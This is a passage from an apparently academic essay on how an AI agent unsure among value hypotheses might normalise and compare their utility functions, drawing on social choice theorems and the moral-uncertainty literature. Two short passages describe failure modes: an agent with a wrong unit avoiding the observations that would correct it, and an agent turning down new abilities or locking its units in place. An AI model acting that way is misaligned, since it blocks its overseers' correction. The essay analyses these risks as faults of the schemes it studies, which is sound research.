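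A badly wrong unit can therefore prevent its own correction. In the thousandfold example, with equal credences and equal stakes apart from the units, the agent expects nine or fewer 2-to-1 observations to be worth nothing, because its choice would stay the same even if they all favoured the hypothesis that the units underweight. Ten would change its choice only if they all favoured that hypothesis. If each observation favours the true hypothesis two times out of three, the agent values ten observations at only about 0.04% of the value of full information. It would skip them if gathering them reduced expected utility by more than that, even though a few dozen observations would probably have corrected its behaviour.

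### Units from people's mistakes

Most methods of reward learning model people's mistakes in a way that provides a unit. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone chooses A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is A's reward minus B's and T is the amount of noise. When T is 1, people choose A about 73% of the time if d is 1 and 88% of the time if d is 2. Under this model, rescaling a hypothesis changes its predictions, so evidence can favour one unit over another. But this works only if errors become rarer as the stakes grow, by the same rule under every hypothesis. Doubling T has the same effect as halving every difference in reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes, either change turns a pair that people label correctly 90% of the time into one they label correctly 75% of the time.

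Someone who makes no mistakes therefore reveals less than someone who makes them predictably. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still learning what they like. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero, it can find the best action, but no method can guarantee finding the sizes of the rewards. If the learner settles into making mistakes by a known rule like the one above, the observer can estimate those sizes from how often the learner takes each action.

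The rule is a strong assumption. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, let the noise vary between responses and prove that multiplying all rewards and noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travellers' choices, notes the same equivalence. Fang and colleagues restore a unit by adding labels for whether each response exceeds each of two quality thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probability 84% and 50%, its average reward must be 1 and its noise about 1. With the same probabilities but thresholds of 0 and 10, both numbers would be ten times larger. The distance between the thresholds is the unit, so comparing two value hypotheses this way requires assuming that this distance matters equally under both.

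There is also evidence that the rule fails. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds (log odds) of choosing A over C should equal the log odds for A over B plus the log odds for B over C. Xing found that votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, depart from this by more than chance would explain. Such departures can reverse a ranking. Suppose equal numbers of people compare each pair, and the log odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first although most people prefer A to B.

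A low error rate may mean only that a difference is easy to see. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate health information over dangerously wrong advice. The Bradley–Terry model gives these two improvements equal importance. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that learns only which response people prefer for each prompt can always find the best language model, because those preferences don't determine how much one prompt matters compared with another.

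Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for each improvement. They collected answers from five raters on more than 25,000 pairs of responses. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with about 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which response people preferred. This is good evidence that choices alone don't fully show how much people care.

Money is a common unit across prompts if an extra dollar is worth the same throughout. But it doesn't measure how much a dollar matters under one value hypothesis compared with another, as Garrabrant noted about using dollars to compare humans and chickens. Money alone doesn't make raters comparable either, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's answers by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. This has no important effect for a single rater, but it determines how much each rater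 counts when they pool five.

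## Can a formula applied to each utility function supply its unit?

Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's answers by the standard deviation of those answers before pooling the raters. An agent could do the same with value hypotheses by dividing each utility function by a measure of how widely its values vary, then weighting the results by credence and adding them. Nobody would have to judge how value under one hypothesis compares with value under another. Economists have long studied rules like this for combining different people's preferences, and a theorem from their field limits what any such rule can achieve.

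### Sen's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule meeting a few modest conditions can turn several people's rankings into a single ranking for the group. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing the rankings with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities does not help, as long as nobody can compare one person's units with another's. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, sets out the conditions exactly. With value hypotheses in place of people, and at least three options, no rule can meet all five:

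- The rule ranks all the options, without cycles, whatever the hypotheses' utility functions are.
- If every hypothesis ranks A above B, the rule does too.
- No single hypothesis settles every comparison regardless of the others.
- How the rule ranks A against B depends only on the utilities of A and B (independence).
- Changing any function's unit or zero point leaves the ranking as it was (non-comparability).

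Together, the last two conditions prevent the rule from using any information in the utilities beyond how they rank the options. Suppose a hypothesis gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0. Changing the unit and zero point can turn these into 1,000 and −5, or any other two numbers in the same order. Non-comparability requires the rule to treat all these pairs alike, and independence stops it from using a third option to tell them apart. The rule can therefore use only the order of A and B under each hypothesis, which is the case Arrow's theorem covers.

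Majority voting shows the trouble with using order alone, because it can rank options in a cycle. Suppose three hypotheses each have credence 1/3. From best to worst, the first ranks the options A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. A total credence of 2/3 then favours A over B, 2/3 favours B over C, and 2/3 favours C over A. Unequal weights don't avoid the problem, since the theorem already allows for them.

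Every rule therefore has to give something up.

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Always follow the most probable hypothesis | The ban on one hypothesis settling everything |
| Add utilities in units fixed in advance | Non-comparability |
| Add utilities in units set by a formula | Independence |
| Multiply utilities, each raised to a power | The free choice of zero point |
| Use one ranking whatever the hypotheses are | Agreement with unanimous hypotheses |

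Bargaining rules like Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's avoid the fixed-unit sum. So do voting rules like the Borda count, which scores an option by how many others it outranks.

There is a good case for giving up independence. In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) considers three options with utilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (α, α) for two people. It seems reasonable to rank the third option last if α is close to 0 and first if α is close to 1. Arrow's version of independence requires the same ranking for every α between 0 and 1.

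But Baccelli argues that giving up independence itself brings in comparisons. A person's preferences fix how far up that person's scale each option lies, as with Bangkok at 40% of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. A rule can compare these percentages across people if it can also use the best and worst options. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens 1999) quotes Arrow making a similar point, that if comparisons between people have to come from their preferences, they must draw on other alternatives, so independence must be given up. The formulas below all make comparisons this way.

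### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 is more encouraging about adding utilities. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state it for a group of people and an observer who ranks lotteries on the group's behalf. Everyone's preferences, including the observer's, meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If everyone in the group likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q, so does the observer, who also strictly prefers p if anyone in the group does. Finally, for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person is not indifferent. Then, whichever utility functions v₁, …, vₙ represent the group's preferences, the observer's utility function must be

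v₀(p) = w₁v₁(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c

where the weights wᵢ are positive and unique.

This is a strong argument for an agent with several value hypotheses to use a mixture. If the agent handles risk consistently and never overrides a ranking on which all its hypotheses agree, it must rank lotteries by some weighted sum of their utility functions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that this still holds approximately when the agent has small lapses. If its utility function departs from unanimous rankings by at most ε, some weighted sum lies within ε/2 of it everywhere.

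However, the theorem does not determine the weights. They are unique only once someone has chosen the observer's preferences and the utility functions that represent the group's preferences. Doubling v₁ halves w₁ and changes nothing else. A diner who ranks meals by the mixture with k = 1 satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, and so does one who uses k = 99. Nascimento notes that the approximate result also holds under any rescaling of the individual functions, so it gives no reason to prefer one normalisation to another.

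Harsanyi's theorem and Sen's are compatible. Harsanyi took one set of preferences and asked what form the combined ranking must have, while Sen asked for a rule that works for every possible set. Such a rule violates non-comparability if its weights stay the same when the functions change scale. To avoid this, each weight has to shrink whenever its function grows, and dividing by a measure of spread achieves this.

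### Six ways to measure spread

Armstrong gives an example of what can go wrong without such a rule. An agent has credence 0.99 in average utilitarianism, which values the average welfare per person, and 0.01 in total utilitarianism, which values the sum. In an otherwise empty universe, it can create one person with a welfare of 2 or a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each. Without rescaling, the first option scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2 and the second scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so the hypothesis with 1% credence decides the choice. If the agent instead rescales each utility function so that the two options differ by 1, the first option wins by 0.99 to 0.01.

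With more than two options, there are several ways to measure a function's spread. The most familiar is the range, the difference between the best and worst options. Fallenstein and Stiennon's norm(u) also uses it. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the range for moral uncertainty, and economists call the resulting sum relative utilitarianism. Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli each objected that this choice was arbitrary and named an alternative that seemed just as natural. Sen's amounts to the average minus the worst, and Sepielli's was the best minus the average. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) adds the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and the mean difference, the average gap between two options picked at random.

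In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* on LessWrong, Armstrong added another formula. It uses an imaginary "random dictator" who picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and does whatever is best under it. Each function's unit is the difference between its highest achievable value and its expected value under the random dictator. Unlike the other formulas, this one sets each unit using the credences and all the other functions.

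The choice of formula can matter even in a small example. Suppose option A has a utility of 8 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, B has 4 and 8, and C has 0 and 4. B is better than C under both hypotheses, so the choice is between A and B. The agent chooses A if its credence in the first hypothesis is above the threshold shown in the table. The last column gives the threshold when a duplicate of C is added to the options.

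| Amount set to 1 | Credence needed for A | With C listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Best minus average | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| Average minus worst | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Standard deviation | 66.7% | 70.1% |
| Mean difference | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Best minus random dictator | 50.0% | 50.0% |

An agent with credence 0.69 in the first hypothesis would choose A from the original list under every formula. If C is listed a second time, the agent would choose B under three of the formulas, even though the duplicate adds no new option and C was never worth choosing.

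### Clones, irrelevant details and negation

Armstrong studied the first five formulas with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill. Of these, only the range is always unaffected by clones, which are options that every hypothesis ranks as equal. Armstrong's later random-dictator formula is also unaffected by clones.

A second test is whether a function's unit stays the same when details irrelevant under every hypothesis are added. Suppose an agent will face one of two equally likely situations, each with two available acts. Under the first hypothesis only the choice in the first situation matters, and under the second only the choice in the second situation matters. In both cases the good act is worth 1 and the bad act 0. By symmetry, the two functions have the same standard deviation over the agent's four possible policies. Now suppose that, in the first situation only, the agent will also see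 whether a distant star looks slightly redder or slightly bluer, with equal probability. Its act can now depend on the colour, and half of the resulting policies choose the first hypothesis's good act for only one of the two colours. The standard deviation of the first function falls by a factor of √2, so dividing by it raises that hypothesis's effective weight by about 41%. With a hundred equally likely shades, the weight would be ten times as large. The mean difference has the same defect, but three other units do not change: the range, the best minus the average, and the average minus the worst. Armstrong considers this a serious worry, because an agent could never set irrelevant facts aside when working out its units.

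The third test is whether a function u and its negative, −u, get the same unit. The range, the variance and the mean difference each give both functions the same unit, but the best value minus the average can give them different units, because the average may be closer to one end of the scale than to the other.

The range therefore passes all three tests, but Armstrong does not consider it the best formula. It gives the worst possible outcome as much importance as the best, even if the agent would never bring the worst about, and Armstrong suspects that this makes an agent vulnerable to extortion. He finds the meaning of the best minus the average more appealing, since it measures how much an agent can improve on acting at random. It is also how much utility, in the function's own units, an agent that knew nothing about its utility function would give up to learn it. But the result depends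 on how one lists the options. Armstrong says the project failed "in a certain sense", because no formula was better than the others in every way.

The random-dictator formula has a different drawback, which Armstrong calls double counting. With two hypotheses, the dictator is more likely to follow the more probable one, so that hypothesis has a smaller expected loss. The formula sets each hypothesis's expected loss to 1, which scales up the more probable hypothesis's values more. The agent then multiplies by credence as well. Measured by the gap between the two hypotheses' best options, credences of 0.6 and 0.4 produce weights in the ratio 2.25 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, and credences of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a ratio of 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Armstrong notes that a group of similar hypotheses gets the same boost. The obvious repairs make the units jump when a credence changes slightly.

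The main argument for variance is that it gives equally probable hypotheses equal influence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, make this precise in two ways. One plots each utility function as a point, with a coordinate for each option. A constant function, which gives every option the same value, has no influence on the choice. Any function's distance from the nearest constant function is proportional to its standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation puts every other function at the same distance. The second approach measures how much a tiny increase in a hypothesis's credence would improve the agent's choices by that hypothesis's standard, before anyone knows how the remaining credence will be divided. Normalising by variance makes this improvement equal for all hypotheses. But Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also find reasonable assumptions under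 which the first approach leads to the range and the second to the mean difference. They tentatively prefer variance because only variance has a reasonable derivation under both approaches.

MacAskill and colleagues address clones by assigning a size to each option. Splitting an option in two divides its size between the two, so the variance stays the same. This removes the inconsistency but requires another input that preferences don't contain. In the example above, giving C twice the size of A or B has the same effect as listing it twice.

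### How an unwanted option can change the choice

The range passes the clone test but still depends on which other options are included. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in the first hypothesis and 0.4 in the second. Option A has utility 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, while option B has utility 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Both utility functions already run from 0 to 1, so A has the higher weighted sum, 0.6 to B's 0.4.

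If we add a third option, C, with utilities of −3 and 0, the first function runs from −3 to 1, so the range formula now divides its differences by 4. This happens even though an agent certain of either hypothesis would never choose C.

| | First hypothesis, rescaled | Second hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 |
| B | 3/4 | 1 | 0.6 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85 |
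| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now wins by 0.85 to 0.6, because the gap between A and B under the first hypothesis has shrunk from the whole scale to a quarter of it. The choice switches from A to B whenever C's utility under the first hypothesis is below −0.5. The first five formulas in the earlier table all reverse the choice here. The random-dictator formula still selects A, because C is not the best option under either hypothesis, but a new option that was best under one of them could change the formula's units.

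Dhillon and Mertens accept this kind of dependence but rule out others. In Brandl's account, an option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and some lottery over the options that remain. Their condition is that adding or removing redundant options must not change how the rest compare. A coin toss between A and B is redundant, but C is not, because no lottery over A and B has a utility of −3 under the first hypothesis. Dhillon and Mertens prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with weakened versions of Arrow's other axioms. This theorem is a better argument for using the range than simplicity is, though someone who finds the reversal unacceptable has a reason to reject the weaker condition.

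An agent could avoid reversals by setting the units once, over every situation it might face. Sen called this kind of rule broad, and a rule that uses only the currently available options narrow. A narrow rule cannot represent one decision as mattering more than another. If the diner's menu has only a burger and a salad, narrow normalisation by range sets k to 1, so the diner eats the burger if their credence that eating meat is wrong is below 0.5, and the threshold would be the same if the meat were human flesh.

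Narrow rules can also lead to cycles. With only two options, all six formulas in the table select the one that ranks higher under the hypotheses with more total credence. If the three hypotheses each have credence 1/3, the agent would therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every narrow rule of the statistical kind produces cycles in some cases, and they favour the broad version.

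MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, although two of them also wrote the other paper. Their main practical reason is that nobody can work out a moral theory's variance over all conceivable options, whereas a person can roughly list the options they face. They also doubt that such cycles would let others exploit an agent. Their practical reason is serious, but it doesn't explain why a terrible option should affect a choice between two good ones.

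### When an AI's abilities grow

For an AI agent, the natural set of options is everything it can do. If the range formula uses this set, the units change whenever the agent gains an ability.

Suppose the paperclip and staple AI can at first make up to 200 of either product. The two ranges are equal, so with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 it prefers 100 paperclips and 20 staples to 30 paperclips and 110 staples, as before. Then it acquires a machine that raises the paperclip maximum to 2,000. The range for paperclips is now ten times as large, so each paperclip counts for a tenth as much. The first plan now scores 0.6 × 100/2,000 + 0.4 × 20/200 = 0.07, and the second scores 0.6 × 30/2,000 + 0.4 × 110/200 = 0.229. The AI now prefers the second plan, although it has learned nothing about which product is valuable.

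New ways to do harm have the same effect. If an AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe under one hypothesis, the range of that hypothesis's utility function grows, and every ordinary loss under it counts for less, even if the AI does not intend to cause the catastrophe. The same thing happened with option C, and it is a bad property for a system whose designers want it to take more care as it becomes more powerful.

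An agent that can foresee such changes may have a reason to turn down the new machine or to lock its units in place first, because its later choices will be mistakes when judged by its present units.

Fixing the units from the start avoids this but creates another problem, which a commenter raised under Armstrong's random-dictator post. By total utilitarianism's standard, much more is at stake in a large universe than in a small one. Suppose the agent can achieve 1 by that standard in a small universe and 1,000,000 in a large one, and the universe has a 1% chance of being large. The expected amount is about 10,000. If the agent counts this amount as one unit and the universe turns out to be large, 100 units are at stake, and total utilitarianism will probably dominate the agent's choices. If the universe turns out to be small, only 0.0001 units are at stake, and total utilitarianism hardly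 affects them.

A reply under the post suggests setting the units separately for each possible size of the universe. Total utilitarianism then has one unit at stake whether the universe is small or large, but each additional happy life is worth a million times less in the large one. That seems wrong for a theory on which a life has the same value wherever it is lived.

### Functions with no highest or lowest value

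A function with no highest or lowest value, such as total utilitarianism's, has no range. Brandl's theorem assumes that every utility function is bounded, and Karni and Weymark assume a finite number of outcomes. The range over outcomes that an agent with limited resources can achieve may be finite, but using that range makes the unit depend on the agent's abilities again.

MacAskill and colleagues say one advantage of variance is that it can handle many unbounded functions once each option has a size. Suppose the options are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and option n has size 1/2ⁿ. A function that gives option n a utility of n has no maximum, but its average is 2 and its variance is also 2. If option n has a utility of 2ⁿ instead, each option adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite, as in the gamble that troubled Bernoulli and Cramer. Smaller sizes for the later options would make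 the average and variance finite, but the choice of sizes would then determine the unit.

### Is an equal say fair?

Lockhart defended scaling by the range by comparing it to democracy. Each qualified voter gets one vote, however strongly they feel, and each moral theory should likewise get the same scale. Sepielli replied that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, an agent that inflates those stakes to match the other theories misrepresents it.

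MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sepielli wherever there is a fact about how two theories compare. They defend equal say only where there is no such fact, arguing that choosing an anchor would then favour one side. Suppose an agent gives a benefit to one person the same value under average and total utilitarianism when nobody else exists. In a world of 8 billion people, that benefit keeps its full value under total utilitarianism but has only one 8-billionth of it under average utilitarianism, so the agent's choices almost always follow total utilitarianism. If the agent instead equates the two values in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the choices almost always follow average utilitarianism. A formula that gives both theories the same spread seems more neutral than either anchor.

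Yet the formulas differ on what counts as an equal say. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has credence 0.01 in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and nearly everything else is permissible. Her remaining credence is in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from 10 billion people living in agony to 10 billion lives saved. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family of four by lying. If the two theories are given the same range, telling the lie is as bad under the first as condemning 10 billion people to agony is under the second. If the utilitarian scale is divided into 20 billion equal steps, saving her family is worth only 4 of them, so Sophie should tell the truth even if her credence in the first theory is one in a hundred million. Equalising variance instead gives the first theory less influence, because most of its options lie at one extreme or the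 other. That result is more plausible, but preferring it for that reason relies on a judgement about how much a lie should matter.

For each lottery, Karni and Weymark find the chance of a person's best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, that the person considers equally good. They measure how strongly the person prefers one lottery to another by the difference between these chances. Their impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength by this measure and everyone else is indifferent. Adding this axiom to Harsanyi's conditions makes all the weights equal on the 0-to-1 scale. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using this measure to compare people is a normative assumption, and that it treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". They cite the economist Lionel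 Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on ethical principle, not science.

Treating people as equals is an attractive principle that may justify ignoring some real differences between them, but it doesn't apply to value hypotheses. If the diner judges that k should be large, an equal-say formula discards that judgement. If the diner has no judgement about k, a formula produces a decision, but the diner still has to choose the formula and the list of options it applies to.

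## Can shared values or a universal scale supply the unit?

A formula uses only a theory's numbers, not what the theory is about. On one version of utilitarianism, only human welfare matters, while on another, the welfare of all sentient animals matters. Most people would say the two theories agree about humans and differ only about animals. MacAskill and colleagues compare them across three possible worlds, assuming that an animal is worth half as much as a human if animals count.

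| World | Only humans count | Animals count, humans worth the same | Animals count, rescaled to the same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

The numbers in the last column imply that someone who comes to believe that animals matter must also conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as before. This affects decisions, such as whether a fund should save 30 humans or 100 animals. If humans are worth the same under both theories, saving the animals is better once the credence that animals count exceeds 60%. With the rescaled numbers, that credence has to exceed 88%.

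Both theories value human welfare for the same reasons, which gives a natural way to compare them. Philosophers have tried to generalise this in two ways. One is to find something that two theories both value and give it the same worth under each. The other is to treat value as a quantity, like mass, that all moral theories describe on one scale.

### Finding common ground

In 2006 the philosopher Jacob Ross suggested looking for two options whose difference in value is the same under both theories and using that difference as the unit. But Ross gave no test for when two differences are the same. Sepielli proposed one in 2009, which treats the differences in value among three options as equal across two theories if the theories agree on the ratios between those differences.

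Hedden shows in *Does MITE Make Right?* that this test contradicts itself. Suppose three worlds each contain one person, with a happiness of 10, 4 or 2. Under both total and average utilitarianism, the gap between the first two worlds is three times the gap between the last two. Now suppose each world contains two people, both with the same happiness as before. The averages are still 10, 4 and 2, and the totals are 20, 8 and 4, so the ratio is again three to one under both theories. Equating the theories' gaps in the one-person worlds makes the gaps in the two-person worlds twice as large under total utilitarianism. Equating them in the two-person worlds requires a unit for total utilitarianism half the size. Sepielli later abandoned the proposal.

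Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness is now x, the policy raises total happiness by 6 billion x and lowers average happiness by x/2. Comparing these changes again requires choosing an anchor, which is a population at which a small benefit to one person matters equally under both theories.

| Population at which a benefit counts equally | Gain under total utilitarianism | Loss under average utilitarianism | Credence in total utilitarianism needed to adopt the policy |
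|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 billion x | x/2 | About 1 in 12 billion |
| 6 billion | x | x/2 | 1/3 |
| 24 billion | x/4 | x/2 | 2/3 |

Hedden calculates the result in the first row and calls it crazy. The other two rows look more reasonable, but their results conflict. The populations before and after the policy are equally natural anchors. With equal credence in the two theories, using the first anchor favours the policy and using the second counts against it.

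Prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, raises a similar problem. MacAskill and colleagues consider a version on which the value of a life is the square root of its length. On this view, saving a 16-year-old who will live nine more years is worth √25 − √16 = 1, and saving a 64-year-old who will live nine more years is worth √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54. A utilitarian who counts years values each at 9. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units if the two scales are matched on the first case, and about 16.5 if they are matched on the second.

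### When is an anchor legitimate?

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, makes what he calls a modest proposal. Instead of matching patterns in the numbers, he looks for a good that both theories value in the same way. In his example, Clara is certain that people should maximise value and that pleasure is valuable, but she is unsure whether beauty is valuable too. One unit of pleasure can then count as 1 under both theories. A unit of beauty is whatever amount equals a unit of pleasure on the theory that values both. If her credence in the pleasure-only theory is p, the expected value of an option is

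pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty

Suppose p is 0.6. An option with 10 units of pleasure and no beauty scores 10. One with 5 units of pleasure and 15 of beauty scores 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 11, so Clara should choose the second.

Even theories that share no values may be comparable through a third. Someone may be unsure whether only pleasure matters, only knowledge matters, or both do. If one discovery is worth ten hours of pleasure under the theory that values both, that person can use the same rate to compare the other two theories.

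Tarsney's approach requires two theories to agree about what kind of value a shared good has, why it has that value, and how much it has. Any doubts about the nature of morality must also be independent of which theory is correct. Suppose Clara thinks that the pleasure-only theory is true only if moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, and that if there are no such facts, morality is the pursuit of whatever people happen to care about, including pleasure and beauty. Both theories value pleasure, but she has no reason to think they value it equally.

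Total and average utilitarianism don't meet these conditions. A total utilitarian values a person's happiness in itself, whereas an average utilitarian values it only for its effect on the average. This is why no population size is the right anchor.

The reasons behind a theory can also determine which of two possible anchors to use. Tarsney compares utilitarianism with a theory that gives twice as much weight to people below some threshold of well-being. The reason may be that deprivation is an additional evil, beyond the unhappiness it causes. In that case, the theory matches utilitarianism for people above the threshold and gives more weight to those below it. Or the reason may be that people who already have enough can't reasonably demand that others value their interests as highly. Then the theory matches utilitarianism for people below the threshold and gives less weight to those above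 it.

A third version asserts the double weight without explaining it. Tarsney thinks a rough comparison may still be possible, in which the theory values people below the threshold at between one and two times what utilitarianism does. That is often enough to settle a choice. Suppose the two theories are equally likely and an agent can give either 10 units of well-being to people below the threshold or some larger amount to people above it. If the larger amount is less than about 13.3, helping the people below is better whichever value in that range is right. If it is more than 15, helping the people above is better. The exact unit matters only when the larger amount is between these figures.

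Some decisions require far less precision. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) describes a doctor with one dose of a drug, a human patient and two sick chimpanzees. The doctor thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees count as much as humans and that they don't count at all. The whole dose would cure either the human, which is worth 100, or both chimpanzees, which is worth 200 if they count. Splitting it would give the human 99% of the benefit and each chimpanzee 50%. If the human's welfare has the same value under both views, splitting the dose has an expected value of 149, and each of the other options has an expected value of 100. Splitting remains best even if the unit for either view is 50 times too large.

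MacAskill and colleagues object that a set of anchors can be inconsistent. Suppose one theory values pleasure and knowledge equally, unit for unit, a second values knowledge and beauty equally, and a third counts one unit of beauty as two of pleasure. If each good has the same value in both theories that include it, one unit of pleasure must be worth two. In a fuller version of the account, Tarsney answers that a good keeps its value across theories unless the agent has some belief that explains why it changes. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes a rational agent needs beliefs about how theories compare, which sceptics doubt. This is a fair objection to Tarsney's account as a full explanation of why comparisons hold, but someone who has such beliefs, as Clara does, can still use them.

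Even with a good anchor, one theory may dominate. Some utilitarians count only people who already exist, while others also count everyone who might live in the future. The obvious anchor is the value of existing people. But when MacAskill and colleagues made the comparison, about 7 billion people were alive, and the paper put the expected number of future people at 10 trillion or more. If a choice affects everyone's interests equally, over a thousand times as much is therefore at stake under the second theory. MacAskill and colleagues accept this result. A factual hypothesis can dominate in the same way. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That hypothesis would have dominated any calculation about whether to go ahead, but nobody would have concluded that destroying the planet must therefore be less bad.

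### Theories on which everything matters more

MacAskill and colleagues also make a more ambitious proposal, that different theories share a single scale of value. Their main argument concerns amplified theories. One theory is an amplified version of another if it ranks all options and gambles the same way but makes every difference in value larger by the same factor. In a utility function, this is only a change of unit, so preferences can't distinguish the two theories and every formula treats them alike. If they are still different theories, there must be more to value than a ranking.

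Suppose a woman believes that the welfare of her family and friends matters ten times as much as that of strangers, because of her relationships with them. She later decides that everyone matters equally. She may have concluded that relationships add no value, so her family matters only as much as strangers always did, or that she has a morally important relationship with everyone, so strangers matter as much as her family always did. MacAskill and colleagues call the first view Benthamite utilitarianism and the second kinship utilitarianism. Both views rank all options identically, but everything is worth ten times as much under the second.

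They give several reasons to think these are different theories. On kinship utilitarianism, the stranger's welfare and the relationship are both reasons to save a stranger, while on Benthamite utilitarianism only the stranger's welfare is. Someone who adopts the Benthamite view might fittingly feel disappointed, while someone who adopts the kinship view might feel newly connected to strangers. The two views are also supported by different arguments, and they affect the woman's choice differently when she is unsure about a third theory. Suppose she has credence 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in a rival with 1 unit at stake. A benefit worth 1 on the Benthamite view has a weighted value of 0.2, which is less than the rival's 0.8. On the kinship view the same benefit is worth 10, so its weighted value is 2.

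The example shows that two theories with the same ranking can compare differently with a third. It is weaker evidence for a universal scale, because most of the comparisons depend on what the woman used to believe. One new theory keeps the value she used to place on strangers, and the other keeps the value she used to place on her family, so common ground with her earlier theory would explain the comparison equally well. Without that earlier theory, the main remaining difference is that one new theory gives more reasons than the other, and two reasons together can be weaker than a single strong one.

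The universal scale also allows a difference that could never affect a decision. Tarsney asked MacAskill and colleagues whether two people could have the same credences and make the same comparisons between theories, but with everything amplified for one of them, and they accept that this is possible. The amplification multiplies every effective weight by the same number, so the two people would always make the same choices.

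MacAskill and colleagues explain what the scale measures by drawing on a debate about mass. Comparativists hold that the basic facts are relations, such as one object being heavier than another. Absolutists hold that each object has some amount of mass in itself, and that these amounts explain the relations. Absolutists can therefore make sense of a world in which everything has twice as much mass. MacAskill and colleagues take the absolutist view of value. They argue that this view also explains ordinary remarks, such as that something is better than one thought, and that anyone who already believes in moral facts has little reason to reject moral properties. However, a balance responds to an object's mass whichever theory of mass is correct, and no comparable instrument exists for value.

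A universal scale would turn the question about units into a question about beliefs. For the diner, averaging k (the wrongness of a burger relative to the dullness of a salad) favoured the salad, but averaging 1/k favoured the burger. On a universal scale, each calculation is correct for a different state of mind. The first is correct when the diner is sure how much dullness matters but unsure how serious the wrong is, and the second when the reverse is true.

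But the diner still needs credences for the different amplifications. MacAskill and colleagues suggest forming them the way people usually form moral views, through intuitions and arguments. An extra year of life for a typical person in a rich country might matter a million times as much under one version of prioritarianism as under utilitarianism, and about as much under another. The first version seems much less plausible. The woman who gave up her special concern for her family should mostly believe the Benthamite version if she did so because utilitarianism is a simpler theory, and the kinship version if she did so because it seemed arbitrary who her relatives happened to be.

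In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) grants for the sake of argument that a universal scale exists, but objects that philosophers' arguments for moral theories give no reason to favour one amplified version of a theory over another. Harsanyi's theorem, for example, supports every amplified version of utilitarianism equally well. If so, the agent has replaced an arbitrary unit with arbitrary credences in the amplified versions. This objection is convincing for a theory considered in the abstract, but less so for someone like the woman in the example, whose reasons for changing her mind favour one version.

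Small credences in very high amplifications can also dominate the average, as total utilitarianism determined the choice in Armstrong's example at a credence of 1%. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, notes more generally that once theories share a scale, one with high enough stakes can determine the choice even at a very low credence. An agent also has to judge which amplifications are more likely, because it is impossible to spread credence evenly over all positive numbers.

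### The sceptics' case

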